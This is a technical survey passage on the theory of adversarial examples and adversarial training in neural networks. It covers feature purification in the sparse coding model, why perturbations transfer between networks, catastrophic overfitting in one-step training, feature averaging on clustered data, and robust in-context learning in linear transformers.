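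Longer training does not let weight decay shrink the mixtures, because the loss gradient persists. Lemma C.22 shows that the average of ℓ′ cannot become very small. If we randomly reverse the signs of some of a clean input's smallest active coefficients, the network's output changes only a little, because the regulariser limits how steeply it can vary. But the label changes with a probability that is not negligible, since some inputs have margins close to zero. When it does, the network cannot classify both versions correctly with high confidence, so some loss remains and its gradient keeps adding to the mixtures. This holds for up to d^(log d)/η iterations, which is more than any polynomial in d.

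The weight decay already used in training multiplies the whole weight vector by a number slightly below 1, so it shrinks the pure feature and the mixture by the same proportion. In the rough calculation above, changing λ rescales both components but leaves their ratio at k/d. Minimising the clean loss doesn't remove the mixture either, because the mixture has almost no effect on clean inputs, and that small effect tends to be in the right direction. Adversarial training changes this by supplying inputs on which the mixture increases the loss.

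Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the vulnerability requires both gradient descent's preference for certain solutions and the sparse structure of the inputs. They mention that when inputs instead resemble a well-behaved mixture of Gaussians and a linear classifier defines the labels, clean training by gradient descent reaches the best possible robust accuracy.

### Why one direction fools many networks

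An adversarial example made for one network often fools a separately trained one. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker can build a perturbation on their own model and use it against a system whose weights they have never seen.

The dense mixtures explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. The random start determines which neuron learns which hidden direction, but every network accumulates the same vector Mw*, which depends only on the data distribution and the labelling rule. Two networks with different starting weights and separate training sets from the same distribution therefore share the weakness, and the perturbation −τ·y·Mw*/‖Mw*‖₂ makes both misclassify. This perturbation is also nearly universal, since it varies across inputs only in its sign, which depends on the label y.

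An attacker can find a suitable direction from labelled examples, without a network. The average of y·x over the examples has components of order 1/d along the hidden directions, with the same signs as w*, so its cosine with Mw* is of constant size. This average has length only about 1/√d, while a single input has length about 1, so estimating it reliably takes many more than d examples.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for data in well-separated clusters. They trained both layers of a ReLU network without a regulariser and again found a small perturbation that depends only on the data distribution. This kind of transfer therefore does not require fixed output weights or the sparse coding model.

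In practice, transfer is less regular than either theory suggests. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations that mislead a network on many inputs and also work on other models, much as we would expect if the models shared a direction. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Goodfellow and colleagues, who used small images, attributed transfer to perturbations that closely align with a model's weight vector. Liu and colleagues later found that this explanation did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs.

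*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici (2021), who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model. If a single shared direction explained most transfer between real networks, such predictions should be fairly easy. The theorem covers networks with the same architecture, training procedure and data distribution, but real networks probably share some weaknesses and differ in others.

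## How adversarial training removes that component

The dense mixtures push the output towards the wrong label on the perturbed inputs in adversarial training, so gradient descent shrinks them. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. They propose it as a general principle about trained networks and prove a version of it for the sparse coding model.

### The feature purification principle

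According to the principle, adversarial training mostly keeps the features that clean training has already found and corrects a small part of each. To make this measurable, *Feature Purification* compares three weight vectors for every neuron i: the random starting weight wᵢ⁽⁰⁾, the weight wᵢ after clean training, and the weight wᵢ′ after adversarial training that starts from wᵢ. The measure of similarity is the absolute cosine,

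θ(u, v) = |⟨u, v⟩| / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂).

The principle consists of three conditions:

1. For most neurons, θ(wᵢ⁽⁰⁾, wᵢ) and θ(wᵢ⁽⁰⁾, wᵢ′) are at most a small constant, such as 0.2.
2. For most neurons, θ(wᵢ, wᵢ′) is at least a large constant, such as 0.8.
3. For most pairs of different neurons i and j, θ(wᵢ, wⱼ′) is at most a small constant, such as 0.2.

A network in the lazy regime violates condition 1 because its weights stay close to their starting values. Condition 2 would fail if adversarial training replaced the old features with new ones. Condition 3 rules out networks whose neurons all point the same way, which would otherwise satisfy condition 2 without having distinct features.

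These conditions are fairly loose. A cosine of 0.8 allows 36% of the squared length of wᵢ′ to lie outside the direction of wᵢ, which is not very small. The conditions also don't test whether the part that changes is a dense mixture.

A small change in angle can greatly affect robustness. In the earlier example with d = 10,000, k = 25 and mixture weights of 0.0025, each neuron already has a cosine of 0.97 with its pure feature, but removing the mixtures raises the ℓ∞ size of the smallest successful attack from 0.00086 to 0.02.

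### What an attacked input does to a neuron

When gradient descent takes a step on an attacked input x + δ, it changes every neuron whose gate is open by

η · ℓ′ · y · (x + δ),

where ℓ′ is the same factor as in clean training, largest on inputs that the network gets wrong. The fast gradient method (FGM) sets δ = −y · τ · ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂. The gradient ∇f(x) is the sum of the weight vectors of all the open neurons. Multiplying δ by y leaves a negative multiple of this sum, so the step subtracts a little of the neurons' combined weight from each of them.

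For the example input with margin 1, the gradient has length 8.2. About 58% of its squared length lies on entries that are zero in the input, where the mixtures of the 25 open neurons add up to 0.0625 per entry. At ℓ2 radius 0.09, FGM changes each zero entry by about 0.0007 and lowers the output from 0.56 to about −0.18, so the network misclassifies the input. The training step then reduces the mixture on each zero entry by 0.0007 · ηℓ′ in every open neuron.

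The clean part of the input still builds the mixture up. If ℓ′ is the same for all inputs that open a given neuron's gate, the clean part adds an average of about 0.00008 · ηℓ′ to each unwanted weight over those inputs. The attack therefore removes the mixture about nine times as fast as the clean part restores it. Without the mixtures, the gradient for the example input has length 5 and lies entirely on the 25 active entries.

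The same comparison works in general while the mixtures still dominate the gradient. At each step, the clean signal adds on the order of k/d² to each unwanted component. The attack removes about (k/d) · τ/√d, because the gate is open with probability k/d and the perturbation has size τ/√d along each hidden direction. The amount removed is larger by a factor of τ√d, which is d^0.32 for k = d^0.36 and τ = 1/√k. A mixture of size k/d therefore disappears after roughly √d/(τη) steps, or d^0.68/η here, while clean training took more than d/η steps to reach its final weights.

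The attack also reduces the pure feature. Along the neuron's own direction, the perturbation has size at most about τ/√k, so it removes at most √k · τ/d per step, while the clean signal adds about 1/d. When τ is well below 1/√k, the clean signal adds more than the attack removes, so the pure feature remains.

### The two theorems on adversarial training

Theorem 5.3 of *Feature Purification* makes this precise for ℓ2 attacks. It takes the network from Theorem 5.1, which clean training has left vulnerable, and continues with adversarial training for about k^(2+c)/η steps at radius

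τ = 1/k^(0.5+c),

where c is a small positive constant. The network then has a robust error of o(1) against the attack used in training. If that attack is FGM, the robust error is o(1) against every perturbation of length up to τ. During this phase, the weights change by only a vanishing fraction of their total size.

Theorem 5.4 covers ℓ∞ attacks, on the earlier assumption that the hidden directions are not too spread out over the input's coordinates. Adversarial training makes the network robust at radius 1/k^(1.75+2c₀), where c₀ is the constant that sets the network's width. After clean training alone, the network fails at the smaller radius 1/k^(2−c₁). (The appendix proves somewhat weaker versions of both halves.)

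The table compares these radii with those of the classifier that sets small coefficients to zero. It leaves out constants and small powers of d, and uses k = d^0.36. The values in brackets are for d = 10,000, where k is about 28.

| Norm | Clean-trained network fails above | Adversarially trained network is robust up to | Thresholded classifier is robust up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √d/k² = d^−0.22 (0.13) | k^−0.5 = d^−0.18 (0.19) | k^−0.5 = d^−0.18 (0.19) |
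| ℓ∞ | k^−2 = d^−0.72 (0.0013) | k^−1.75 = d^−0.63 (0.0030) | k^−1 = d^−0.36 (0.036) |

In ℓ2, adversarial training achieves almost all the robustness of the thresholded classifier. In ℓ∞, it provably improves on clean training by a factor of about k^0.25, but the guaranteed radius is still a factor of k^0.75 smaller than the thresholded classifier's. The trained network could be more robust than this, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the radius it can withstand.

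### Competing with the pure network

Training a ReLU network is usually hard to analyse because the loss is not convex in the weights. Changing a neuron's weights wᵢ alters its output and can also switch its gate. In the adversarial phase, the gates hardly depend on the part of the weights that needs to change, so the problem is almost convex.

Split each clean-trained weight into

wᵢ = pᵢ + vᵢ,

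where pᵢ contains the few hidden directions that the neuron has learned, and vᵢ is the remainder, mostly the dense mixture. For a lucky neuron, pᵢ is the pure feature. Its response to a clean input is either zero or at least of order 1/√k. The remainder responds to an attacked input by at most about k/d + τk/√d. At τ = 1/√k, the larger of these terms is √(k/d), which is below 1/√k because k is less than √d. So the remainder can't open or close the gate on a typical input, and neither can a perturbation of length well below 1/√k acting on pᵢ. As long as the gates stay the same, the output is a linear function of the remainder.

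Let Wₜ stand for all the weights at step t of adversarial training, starting from the clean-trained weights W₀, and let P stand for the pure parts pᵢ of W₀. At each step, freeze the gates as they are for Wₜ on the attacked inputs. For any other set of weights U, let Lₜ(U) be the average loss on those same attacked inputs when U replaces Wₜ but the gates stay frozen. At U = Wₜ, this has the same value and gradient as the loss that training is reducing. It is also convex in U, because the output is now linear in the weights and the logistic loss is convex. Therefore

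Lₜ(Wₜ) − Lₜ(P) ≤ ⟨∇Lₜ(Wₜ), Wₜ − P⟩.

If we leave out the regulariser, which hardly matters over so few steps, a gradient step changes the squared distance to P as follows:

‖Wₜ₊₁ − P‖² = ‖Wₜ − P‖² − 2η⟨∇Lₜ(Wₜ), Wₜ − P⟩ + η²‖∇Lₜ(Wₜ)‖².

As in the proof of clean accuracy, each step therefore moves the network closer to P whenever its loss is higher than P's, apart from the last term, which is negligible for a small step size. Since the squared distance can't fall below zero, adding up T steps gives the key inequality:

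average of Lₜ(Wₜ) ≤ average of Lₜ(P) + ‖W₀ − P‖²/(2ηT) + a term of order η.

The average loss under attack is at most that of the pure network plus a term that depends on the initial distance to the pure network.

Each mixture has about d components of size k/d, so its squared length is about k²/d. The squared distance, summed over roughly d neurons, is therefore about k². With T = k^(2+c)/η, dividing this by ηT gives a term of order k^(−c), which tends to zero. The squared length of all the weights together is about d, so the mixtures account for only a fraction k²/d of it. These estimates explain both the number of steps in Theorem 5.3 and the small change in the weights.

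The pure network P must also have a low loss under attack. On clean inputs, removing the mixtures changes the output by only about k²/d, so P keeps the low loss that clean training achieved. The attacker can shift the roughly k active pure features by a total of at most about √k · τ = k^(−c). Both changes vanish as d and k grow. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, so a small average loss under attack means a small error under that attack. As with clean accuracy, the argument covers most training steps but not necessarily all of them.

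The proof by Gao and colleagues for very wide networks has the same structure, but it needs an enormous width to guarantee that robust weights exist near a random initialization. On the sparse coding data, clean training has already brought the network close to robust weights.

### Where the limits on the radius come from

The argument also requires the gates to stay stable while the weights move. A rough worst-case estimate of how far a neuron can drift reproduces two of the theory's less obvious exponents.

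An ℓ2 attack adds a vector of length at most τ to each input, and a neuron's gate is open on a fraction k/d of inputs. If every step pushed the neuron in the same direction, k²/η steps would move it by τk³/d. A new attack of length τ could use this drift to change the neuron's response by τ²k³/d. At τ = 1/√k, this change is k²/d, which must stay below the threshold of about 1/√k. This requires k^2.5 < d, or k below about d^0.4. The main example, k = d^0.36, satisfies this.

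In ℓ∞ with M equal to the identity, each of the neuron's d weights can drift by τk³/d. An attacker who changes every entry by τ can then alter the neuron's response by τ²k³. The dimension has cancelled out, and keeping this below 1/√k requires

τ < k^(−1.75).

This count pessimistically assumes that all the steps push in the same direction, so at least part of the gap between k^(−1.75) and the ideal 1/k may come from the proof. A more basic obstacle is that an ℓ∞ attack larger than k^(−1.5) can open any neuron's gate from the first step, because the absolute weights in a clean-trained mixture sum to about k. A proof for such radii would have to account for changes in the gates.

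### From a one-step attack to every attack

FGM is a weak attack on neural networks in general, so it seems surprising that training against it should protect the sparse coding network from everything else. The reason is that on almost every input, no perturbation within the radius switches a gate. The output is then a linear function of the perturbation:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ τ.

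Among all perturbations of length τ, the one that FGM chooses lowers y·f the most, by τ‖∇f(x)‖₂. The network is therefore robust at x when

y·f(x) > τ‖∇f(x)‖₂,

apart from the small approximation error. A correct answer on the FGM input implies the same inequality, so it also implies a correct answer for every other perturbation of that size.

Training can satisfy the inequality by raising the output on the left or shortening the gradient on the right. Removing the mixtures shortens the gradient from about k²/√d, its length in the clean-trained network, to √k, its length with the pure features alone. At k = d^0.36, these lengths are d^0.22 and d^0.18.

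Theorem 5.3 gives a weaker guarantee for other training attacks. For example, if the attack always returned δ = 0, adversarial training would simply continue clean training, and the robust error against that attack would equal the clean error.

### When one-step training fails

Training can also make an ordinary deep network resist a one-step attack by bending the loss surface so that the attack misses the dangerous perturbations. *Fast is better than free* (2020) called the result "catastrophic overfitting". During training against the fast gradient sign method, the network's accuracy under projected gradient descent suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training data. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks overfit to one-step attacks at large perturbation radii.

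Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that this failure does not lower accuracy on clean images and often raises accuracy under the one-step attack, sometimes above clean accuracy. They took a network that had failed in this way after training at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and varied the size of the one-step attack. Accuracy was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. If the network were nearly linear within the radius, a longer step in the same harmful direction could only lower its accuracy. The network had learned to classify images correctly near the perturbation size used in training, but was wrong in a region between the clean image and perturbations of that size.

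*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) links the failure to the loss of local linearity. It measures local linearity by comparing the gradient of the loss at an input with the gradient at a nearby point. In one run, this measure fell sharply when the collapse occurred, at around epoch 23. The failure can also occur in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require depth.

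Teymourian and colleagues use a similar measure, the cosine between the gradient g that the attack uses and the gradient at the attacked input. For a small step of size α in direction v,

1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input and (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv at right angles to g. In one training run on CIFAR-10, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated.

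For the sparse coding network, this cosine is almost exactly 1. While the gates stay fixed, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of ∇f at every point within the radius. The loss is still curved because it is a logistic function of the output, but Hv is parallel to g, so the right-hand side is zero.

Several conditions of Theorem 5.3 keep the network in this regime. Training starts close to the pure network and ends before the weights can move far, and the biases cannot create new bends within the radius. Deep networks are usually trained without these restrictions. The data may matter too. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) explores how features that help a network tell the classes apart, but that an attacker can easily alter, might cause the collapse.

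Adding random noise to the one-step attack helps without extra computation, but according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), the collapse returns at larger radii even with a version designed to prevent it. Teymourian and colleagues also vary the step size at random, and lower the maximum step size when the loss surface curves. This consistently prevented the collapse in their experiments. Their results suggest that one-step training can work well in deep networks, but only if something keeps the loss surface close to linear. In the sparse coding proof, the near-linearity comes from the data and the starting weights.

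### Changing features and changing coefficients

At the radii where Theorem G.1 applies, adversarial training cannot make the neural tangent kernel (NTK) robust. The kernel has no counterpart to P, because every choice of coefficients has a robust error of about one half or more. Its average loss under the worst allowed attack is therefore at least about ½ · log 2, or 0.35. The NTK's output is exactly linear in its coefficients, so the loss on attacked inputs is convex and the key inequality holds without any argument about stable gates. Even so, training can only approach the lowest loss that the kernel can achieve, which is still subject to this bound.

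The neural tangent kernel is limited against adversarial perturbations because training cannot turn its random gates towards the hidden directions. Training can change only the coefficient that multiplies each gate. A ReLU neuron uses the same vector wᵢ for both the gate and the coefficient, so when clean training aligns wᵢ with a hidden direction, it also makes the gate reliable.

Clean training therefore does most of the feature learning that robustness needs, even though the network it produces is not robust. The adversarial phase that follows is nearly linear in the weights. If one froze the gates after clean training and adjusted only the coefficients, the resulting kernel model could still represent the pure network, and the same inequality would show that adversarial training finds a robust solution.

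### What the proof requires

Theorem 5.3 depends on starting from clean-trained weights. At random initialization, a neuron's weight vector has length about σ₀√d, but its threshold is only about σ₀√(2 log d). With d = 10,000, an attack of length 0.1 can change the neuron's response by 10σ₀, more than twice the threshold of 4.3σ₀. The gates are then as unreliable as those of the NTK, and the frozen-gate argument fails. In practice, adversarial training often starts from random weights. The theorem doesn't show that this would fail on sparse data, but proving that it works would require explaining how the network learns its features while under attack.

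The hand-set biases are a more artificial ingredient. Their final value is just above the attack radius and close to the smallest active coefficient, which prevents perturbations from switching gates. If gradient descent could also adjust the biases during adversarial training, it might keep them near this value, or it might lower the loss on FGM inputs by moving thresholds into the region that the attacker can reach. The theorem does not show which would happen.

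The network has only two layers, and its output weights stay fixed. In a deeper network, each layer's features are the next layer's inputs, so a small mixture in an early layer could change what later layers respond to. Microsoft Research describes the finding as "still very provisional" and mentions "hierarchical feature purification" as a possible extension to deeper networks.

The guarantee is also asymptotic. The excess loss in the key inequality and the attacker's effect on the pure features both shrink like k^(−c), but with c = 0.01 this factor is still 0.97 at k = 28 and falls to 0.1 only at k = 10^100. The rough calculations for a single neuron suggest that purification also happens at ordinary sizes, but the theorem does not prove this.

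## Later theories of non-robust features and adversarial training

The proof of feature purification covers one training procedure on one kind of data. Later theories change the data, the network or the procedure. They differ on what clean training gets wrong and on whether adversarial training needs to change the first layer.

### Pure features as the best solution under attack

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, keep the sparse coding model but study which weights minimise the average loss under attack, not how training reaches them. Their result therefore doesn't depend on the starting weights or on a schedule for the biases.

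Each neuron in their network outputs ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ if its absolute value reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise. Let uᵢⱼ be the weight of neuron i on hidden direction j, and let θⱼ be the sum of these weights over all neurons. On a clean input, almost every neuron that contains an active direction reaches the threshold. The network's output is therefore close to ⟨θ, z⟩, and the clean loss hardly depends on how the network divides θ among its neurons.

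The loss under attack does depend on it. The fast gradient method (FGM) with radius τ shifts the output by τ times the length of the gradient. The gradient's component along direction j is the sum of uᵢⱼ over the open neurons. If direction j is active, all the neurons that contain it are open, and the component is θⱼ. If direction j is inactive, the component is zero unless some neuron combines j with an active direction. So

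‖θ_active‖₂ ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖θ‖₂

where θ_active keeps only the entries of θ for active directions. The gradient reaches the lower limit on every input only if each neuron contains a single direction.

In the earlier example with d = 10,000 and 25 active entries of size 0.2, suppose the network has one neuron for every group of four entries, with weights of 1 or −1 and a threshold of 0.1. If the active entries fall in different groups, they activate 25 neurons, which together take 100 entries as input. The gradient has length 10, compared with 5 for a network of pure features. On the input with margin 1, a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 reverses the answer, whereas the pure network withstands perturbations of length up to about 0.19.

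Xing and colleagues prove that many networks have a clean loss within a vanishing amount of the minimum but a loss under attack well above its minimum. If the loss under attack is close enough to its minimum, all but a vanishing fraction of the neurons each contain exactly one hidden direction.

Both statements apply only to networks in which each neuron contains far fewer than d/k directions, with weights of similar size and consistent signs. The theorem therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't cover the dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed in *Feature Purification*. The theorem also requires sparsity, because if every direction were always active, the two limits on the gradient would coincide and pure neurons would give no advantage.

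### What a later task inherits

Pure neurons can be useful for tasks other than the one they were trained on. A developer can keep the first layer and fit new output weights to a different task with the same hidden directions. Whatever the new output weights are, an inactive direction can't affect the gradient through a neuron that an active direction opened. Xing and colleagues prove that training the output weights on clean data is then enough to limit the extra loss under attack to order τ√k. If the first layer also comes from clean training, the extra loss can be much larger.

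They extend the argument to contrastive learning, which uses unlabelled data. The network compares two inputs and learns to tell whether both are views of the same object. Almost all the pressure towards pure neurons comes from pairs of different objects. If an attacker adds a little of an inactive direction to one input, the comparison changes only if the other input contains that direction. Two views of the same object have the same active directions, so the attack has almost no effect on those pairs.

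A simulation with d = 1,000 and k = 10 is consistent with this. As the number of directions per neuron rose from 1 to 10, the average loss under attack on pairs of different objects rose from 0.83 to 0.99, while the loss on matching pairs stayed the same.

Xing and colleagues also trained a deep image network on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer on the same dataset. They then attacked the resulting network with projected gradient descent at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

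| Training of the original network | Training of the new last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |

Most of the robustness evidently came from the earlier layers, but it transferred much less well between datasets. Networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, then given a last layer trained on clean data, reached only 11% to 19% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. This may be because the datasets don't meet the theorem's requirement that they share the same features.

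### Averages of cluster directions

The analysis by Xing and colleagues shows that clean training has non-robust solutions, but not which solution it reaches. Work on clustered data does show which one it reaches. In these data models, each input is the centre of one of K clusters plus random noise. The centres have equal length and are at right angles or nearly so, and every cluster has a fixed label.

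Take K = 16, with the first 16 coordinate axes as the centres. The first eight clusters have the label +1 and the other eight have the label −1. Ignore the noise. A network with two neurons can classify all the clusters correctly:

F(x) = ReLU(x₁ + … + x₈) − ReLU(x₉ + … + x₁₆).

At the first centre, x₁ is 1 and the other entries are 0, so F = 1. If an attacker lowers each of the first eight entries by 1/16 and raises each of the other eight by 1/16, both sums become 0.5 and the output falls to zero. This perturbation has length 1/4, and a slightly longer one in the same direction reverses the answer.

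Compare this with a network that has one neuron per cluster and squares each neuron's output:

G(x) = ReLU(x₁)² + … + ReLU(x₈)² − ReLU(x₉)² − … − ReLU(x₁₆)².

After the same attack, the positive part of G is 0.88 and the negative part is 0.03. The smallest perturbation that brings G to zero has length √2/2, or about 0.71. It lowers x₁ by 0.5 and raises one of the last eight entries by 0.5. No classifier could withstand larger perturbations on both clusters, because this length is half the distance between their centres.

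Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, derived a limit of 1/√K for the averaged network, where K is the number of clusters, and 0.71 for the other network, regardless of K. They also showed that both values remain accurate when the noise is small enough.

### Why clean training averages the clusters

Frei and colleagues showed that clean training produces a network with the same weakness as F, even though a robust ReLU network exists. Their robust network has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on all other clusters. It withstands perturbations up to an eighth of the norm of a cluster centre.

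Their proof concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, a known theorem describes where the weights are heading. Their direction approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

At such a point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues show that the clusters' total weights in these sums are all of the same order. The network therefore responds to all K centres at once, and a perturbation of order 1/√K times the length of a centre can fool it. This holds for any width and any starting weights, provided training reaches a low loss.

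Min and Vidal conjectured that training from very small weights leads to the averaged network. Early in training, the neurons change direction but grow little. All positive clusters that activate a neuron with a positive output weight affect its direction equally, so the neuron turns towards their average.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of this conjecture for gradient descent with fixed output weights and exactly orthogonal centres. Each neuron's weight vector ends up close to a multiple of the sum of the centres for its label. The clusters get nearly equal weights because the loss gradient is larger on clusters that the network classifies less confidently, so their weights catch up. The proof requires d to be at least of order K^10, but averaging also appeared in a simulation with K = 10 and d = 3,072.

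Clean training on clustered data therefore doesn't find nearly pure features. The biases may explain part of the difference from *Feature Purification*, which sets the bias by hand so that each lucky neuron responds to only one hidden direction. Li, Pan and colleagues train the biases, which stay close to zero, so each neuron continues to respond to every cluster that has the neuron's label.

The papers on clusters don't analyse adversarial training, but two of them propose other remedies. One is to give the network more detailed labels. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that if the network learns to predict the cluster, adding up the probabilities of the clusters with each label gives a classifier that is robust to perturbations up to a constant fraction of the length of a centre. Detailed labels don't guarantee this by themselves. Gradient descent happens to avoid a network that also predicts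 every cluster correctly but is as fragile as F, in which the neurons combine each centre with the sum of all centres of the same label.

The other remedy is to change the activation. Min and Vidal raise each neuron's ReLU output to a power p and rescale it by the length of the weight vector. Each cluster then pulls on the neuron in proportion to the cosine between the neuron and the cluster's centre, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two centres of the same label. With p = 1 they pull equally, and the neuron moves towards their average. With p = 2 the closer centre pulls twice as hard, which matches the ratio of the cosines and leaves that ratio unchanged. With p = 3 it pulls four times as hard, so the neuron turns towards that centre.

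When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, larger values of p made the networks more robust without adversarial training. But the neurons didn't align with individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### Strong rare features and weak common ones

In the models so far, all the hidden directions are equally useful. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, assume instead that some features are robust and others aren't.

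Li and Li's inputs consist of many patches, like the small regions of an image that a convolutional network examines. Each class has a robust direction u and a non-robust direction v. A few patches contain αu plus noise, and most contain βv plus noise, where α is much larger than β. Li and Li compare u to a cat's ears and v to faint textures in the background. The attacker's ℓ∞ radius is large enough to erase v from every patch and insert another class's non-robust direction, but far too small to erase u.

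A network can classify clean inputs almost perfectly using either the robust directions alone or the non-robust ones alone. Which it learns depends on how fast each grows. Write a filter's weights as Au + Bv. Li and Li use a smoothed ReLU that behaves like the power q near zero, with q = 3 in their main analysis. Early in clean training, the growth per step is proportional to

A^(q−1) · Σ α^q for the robust direction, and
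B^(q−1) · Σ β^q for the non-robust direction,

where each sum runs over the patches that contain that direction. In their simulation, one patch has α = 2 and 15 patches have β = 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the non-robust direction grows faster. If A and B start out equal, A has only roughly doubled by the time B becomes large. The training loss then falls, and with it the gradient that would make A grow.

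Li and Li prove that training on clean data produces a network with almost no clean error but a robust error close to 1. The perturbation that causes the network to misclassify replaces the non-robust directions with those of another class. This perturbation doesn't depend on the trained weights, which could help explain why attacks transfer between networks.

The preference for weak features comes partly from the assumptions, which require the non-robust sum to be much larger than the robust sum. With q = 4, the robust sum in the simulation would be 16 and the non-robust sum 15, so the robust direction would grow slightly faster. The theorem shows that many weak signals can outweigh a few strong ones, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do in real images.

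Adversarial training reverses the outcome in two phases. The attack takes one gradient step on the input and cuts off any change larger than the radius. At first the weights are small, so the gradient is small, the attack has little effect, and the non-robust component B grows as in clean training. Once B is large enough, the attack erases v from the patches and B stops growing. The attack can remove only a limited part of u, so the robust component A continues to grow and eventually dominates. The final network has a robust error of o(1) against every perturbation within the radius.

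In the simulation, the change came after about 150 epochs. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero accuracy under attack. This first phase probably depends on the type of attack. The fast gradient sign method always uses its full radius, so it could suppress the non-robust directions from the start.

Li and Li's theorem starts from random weights, unlike the theorem in *Feature Purification*. It also describes a much larger change than purification. In their model, clean training mostly learns v, and adversarial training mostly learns u, which is orthogonal to v. Replacing v with u would make the cosine between a neuron's old and new weights close to zero, whereas the purification principle requires at least about 0.8.

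Li and Li report that clean training also favours non-robust features on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They built their non-robust test images by matching the internal representation of a cleanly trained network, and their robust images by matching that of an adversarially trained one. Each kind of training did well on its own kind of image, which is not very surprising given how the images were built.

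### When the first layer needs no adversarial training

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, describe a setting in which clean training gives an adequate first layer. The task is to predict a number y from an input x, and the average of y given x depends only on a few projections ⟨u₁, x⟩, ⟨u₂, x⟩, …. Researchers call this a multi-index model. The directions u₁, u₂, … span the relevant subspace.

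The theorem's main assumption is that y and the relevant part of the input are jointly independent of the rest of the input. Given this assumption, some function of the relevant part alone achieves the lowest possible average squared error under ℓ2 attacks.

To see why, take any predictor f and let h be its average over the irrelevant part of the input. Consider a weaker attacker who chooses a perturbation within the relevant subspace without looking at the irrelevant part. For each such perturbation, the average squared error of f is at least the squared error of its average prediction, which equals h at the perturbed point because of the independence. So even against the weaker attacker, f does no better than h. The full attacker can't increase h's error any further, since perturbations outside the relevant subspace don't affect h.

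One can therefore use clean training to find the relevant subspace, then freeze the first layer and adversarially train only the second. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for the second stage doesn't grow with the input dimension. However, it grows very quickly with the number of relevant directions, which they treat as a small constant. They assume that one can find the best second layer under attack, and leave open how to compute it.

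This seems to contradict the need for purification. On noiseless sparse coding data, the label depends on a single projection, ⟨Mw*, x⟩ = ⟨w*, z⟩. If the theorem applied, the best predictor under attack would be a function of this projection. But perturbations of ℓ2 norm on the order of 1/√d can defeat every such function, for the same reason they defeat the linear classifier. The thresholded classifier withstands much larger perturbations.

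The theorem doesn't apply because these data violate its independence assumption. A typical z has only about k non-zero entries, and adding any non-zero multiple of w* would make almost all the others non-zero, so the rest of the input determines the projection onto w* exactly. The thresholded classifier uses this when it discards small changes in coefficients that should be zero. If the inputs were Gaussian with independent coordinates, the rest of the input would contain no information about the projection for purified neurons to use.

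Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues don't need to assume that all the relevant features are robust, because adversarial training of the second layer can select the ones that are. But the first layer must already have learned those robust features, and in Li and Li's model, clean training largely fails to learn them. Adversarial training of the last layer alone also did poorly in Xing and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, giving only 10.9% accuracy under attack. That layer was linear, so a more flexible one might have done better.

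### Attention and deeper networks

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) presents a theory of simplified transformers with any number of attention layers. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The simplified network receives labelled examples and a new input, and predicts the new input's label without changing its weights. An attacker may perturb the new input but not the examples.

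In every task, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. Each task rotates the data at random, so the network has to work out the rotation from the examples. Before the rotation, the most robust classifier possible has the weights

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ,

where λ is zero without an attack and grows with the ℓ2 radius. The best classifier for clean inputs is Σ⁻¹μ, which gives a large weight to any coordinate with little noise, even if its signal is weak.

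Suppose one coordinate has mean 2 and variance 4, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04. The best weights on clean inputs are 0.5 and 5. At radius 0.44, λ is about 1 and the most robust weights are 0.40 and 0.19, so the coordinate with the larger mean now has the larger weight. Switching to these weights lowers the robust error from 56% to 21% but raises the clean error from 8% to 15%.

Kumano proves that adversarial training over many tasks leads the transformer to this robust classifier, even on new tasks. Its robust error exceeds the best possible robust error by at most order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N the number of examples per task. After clean training, a gap remains no matter how much data is used, unless Σ⁻¹μ already points in the robust direction.

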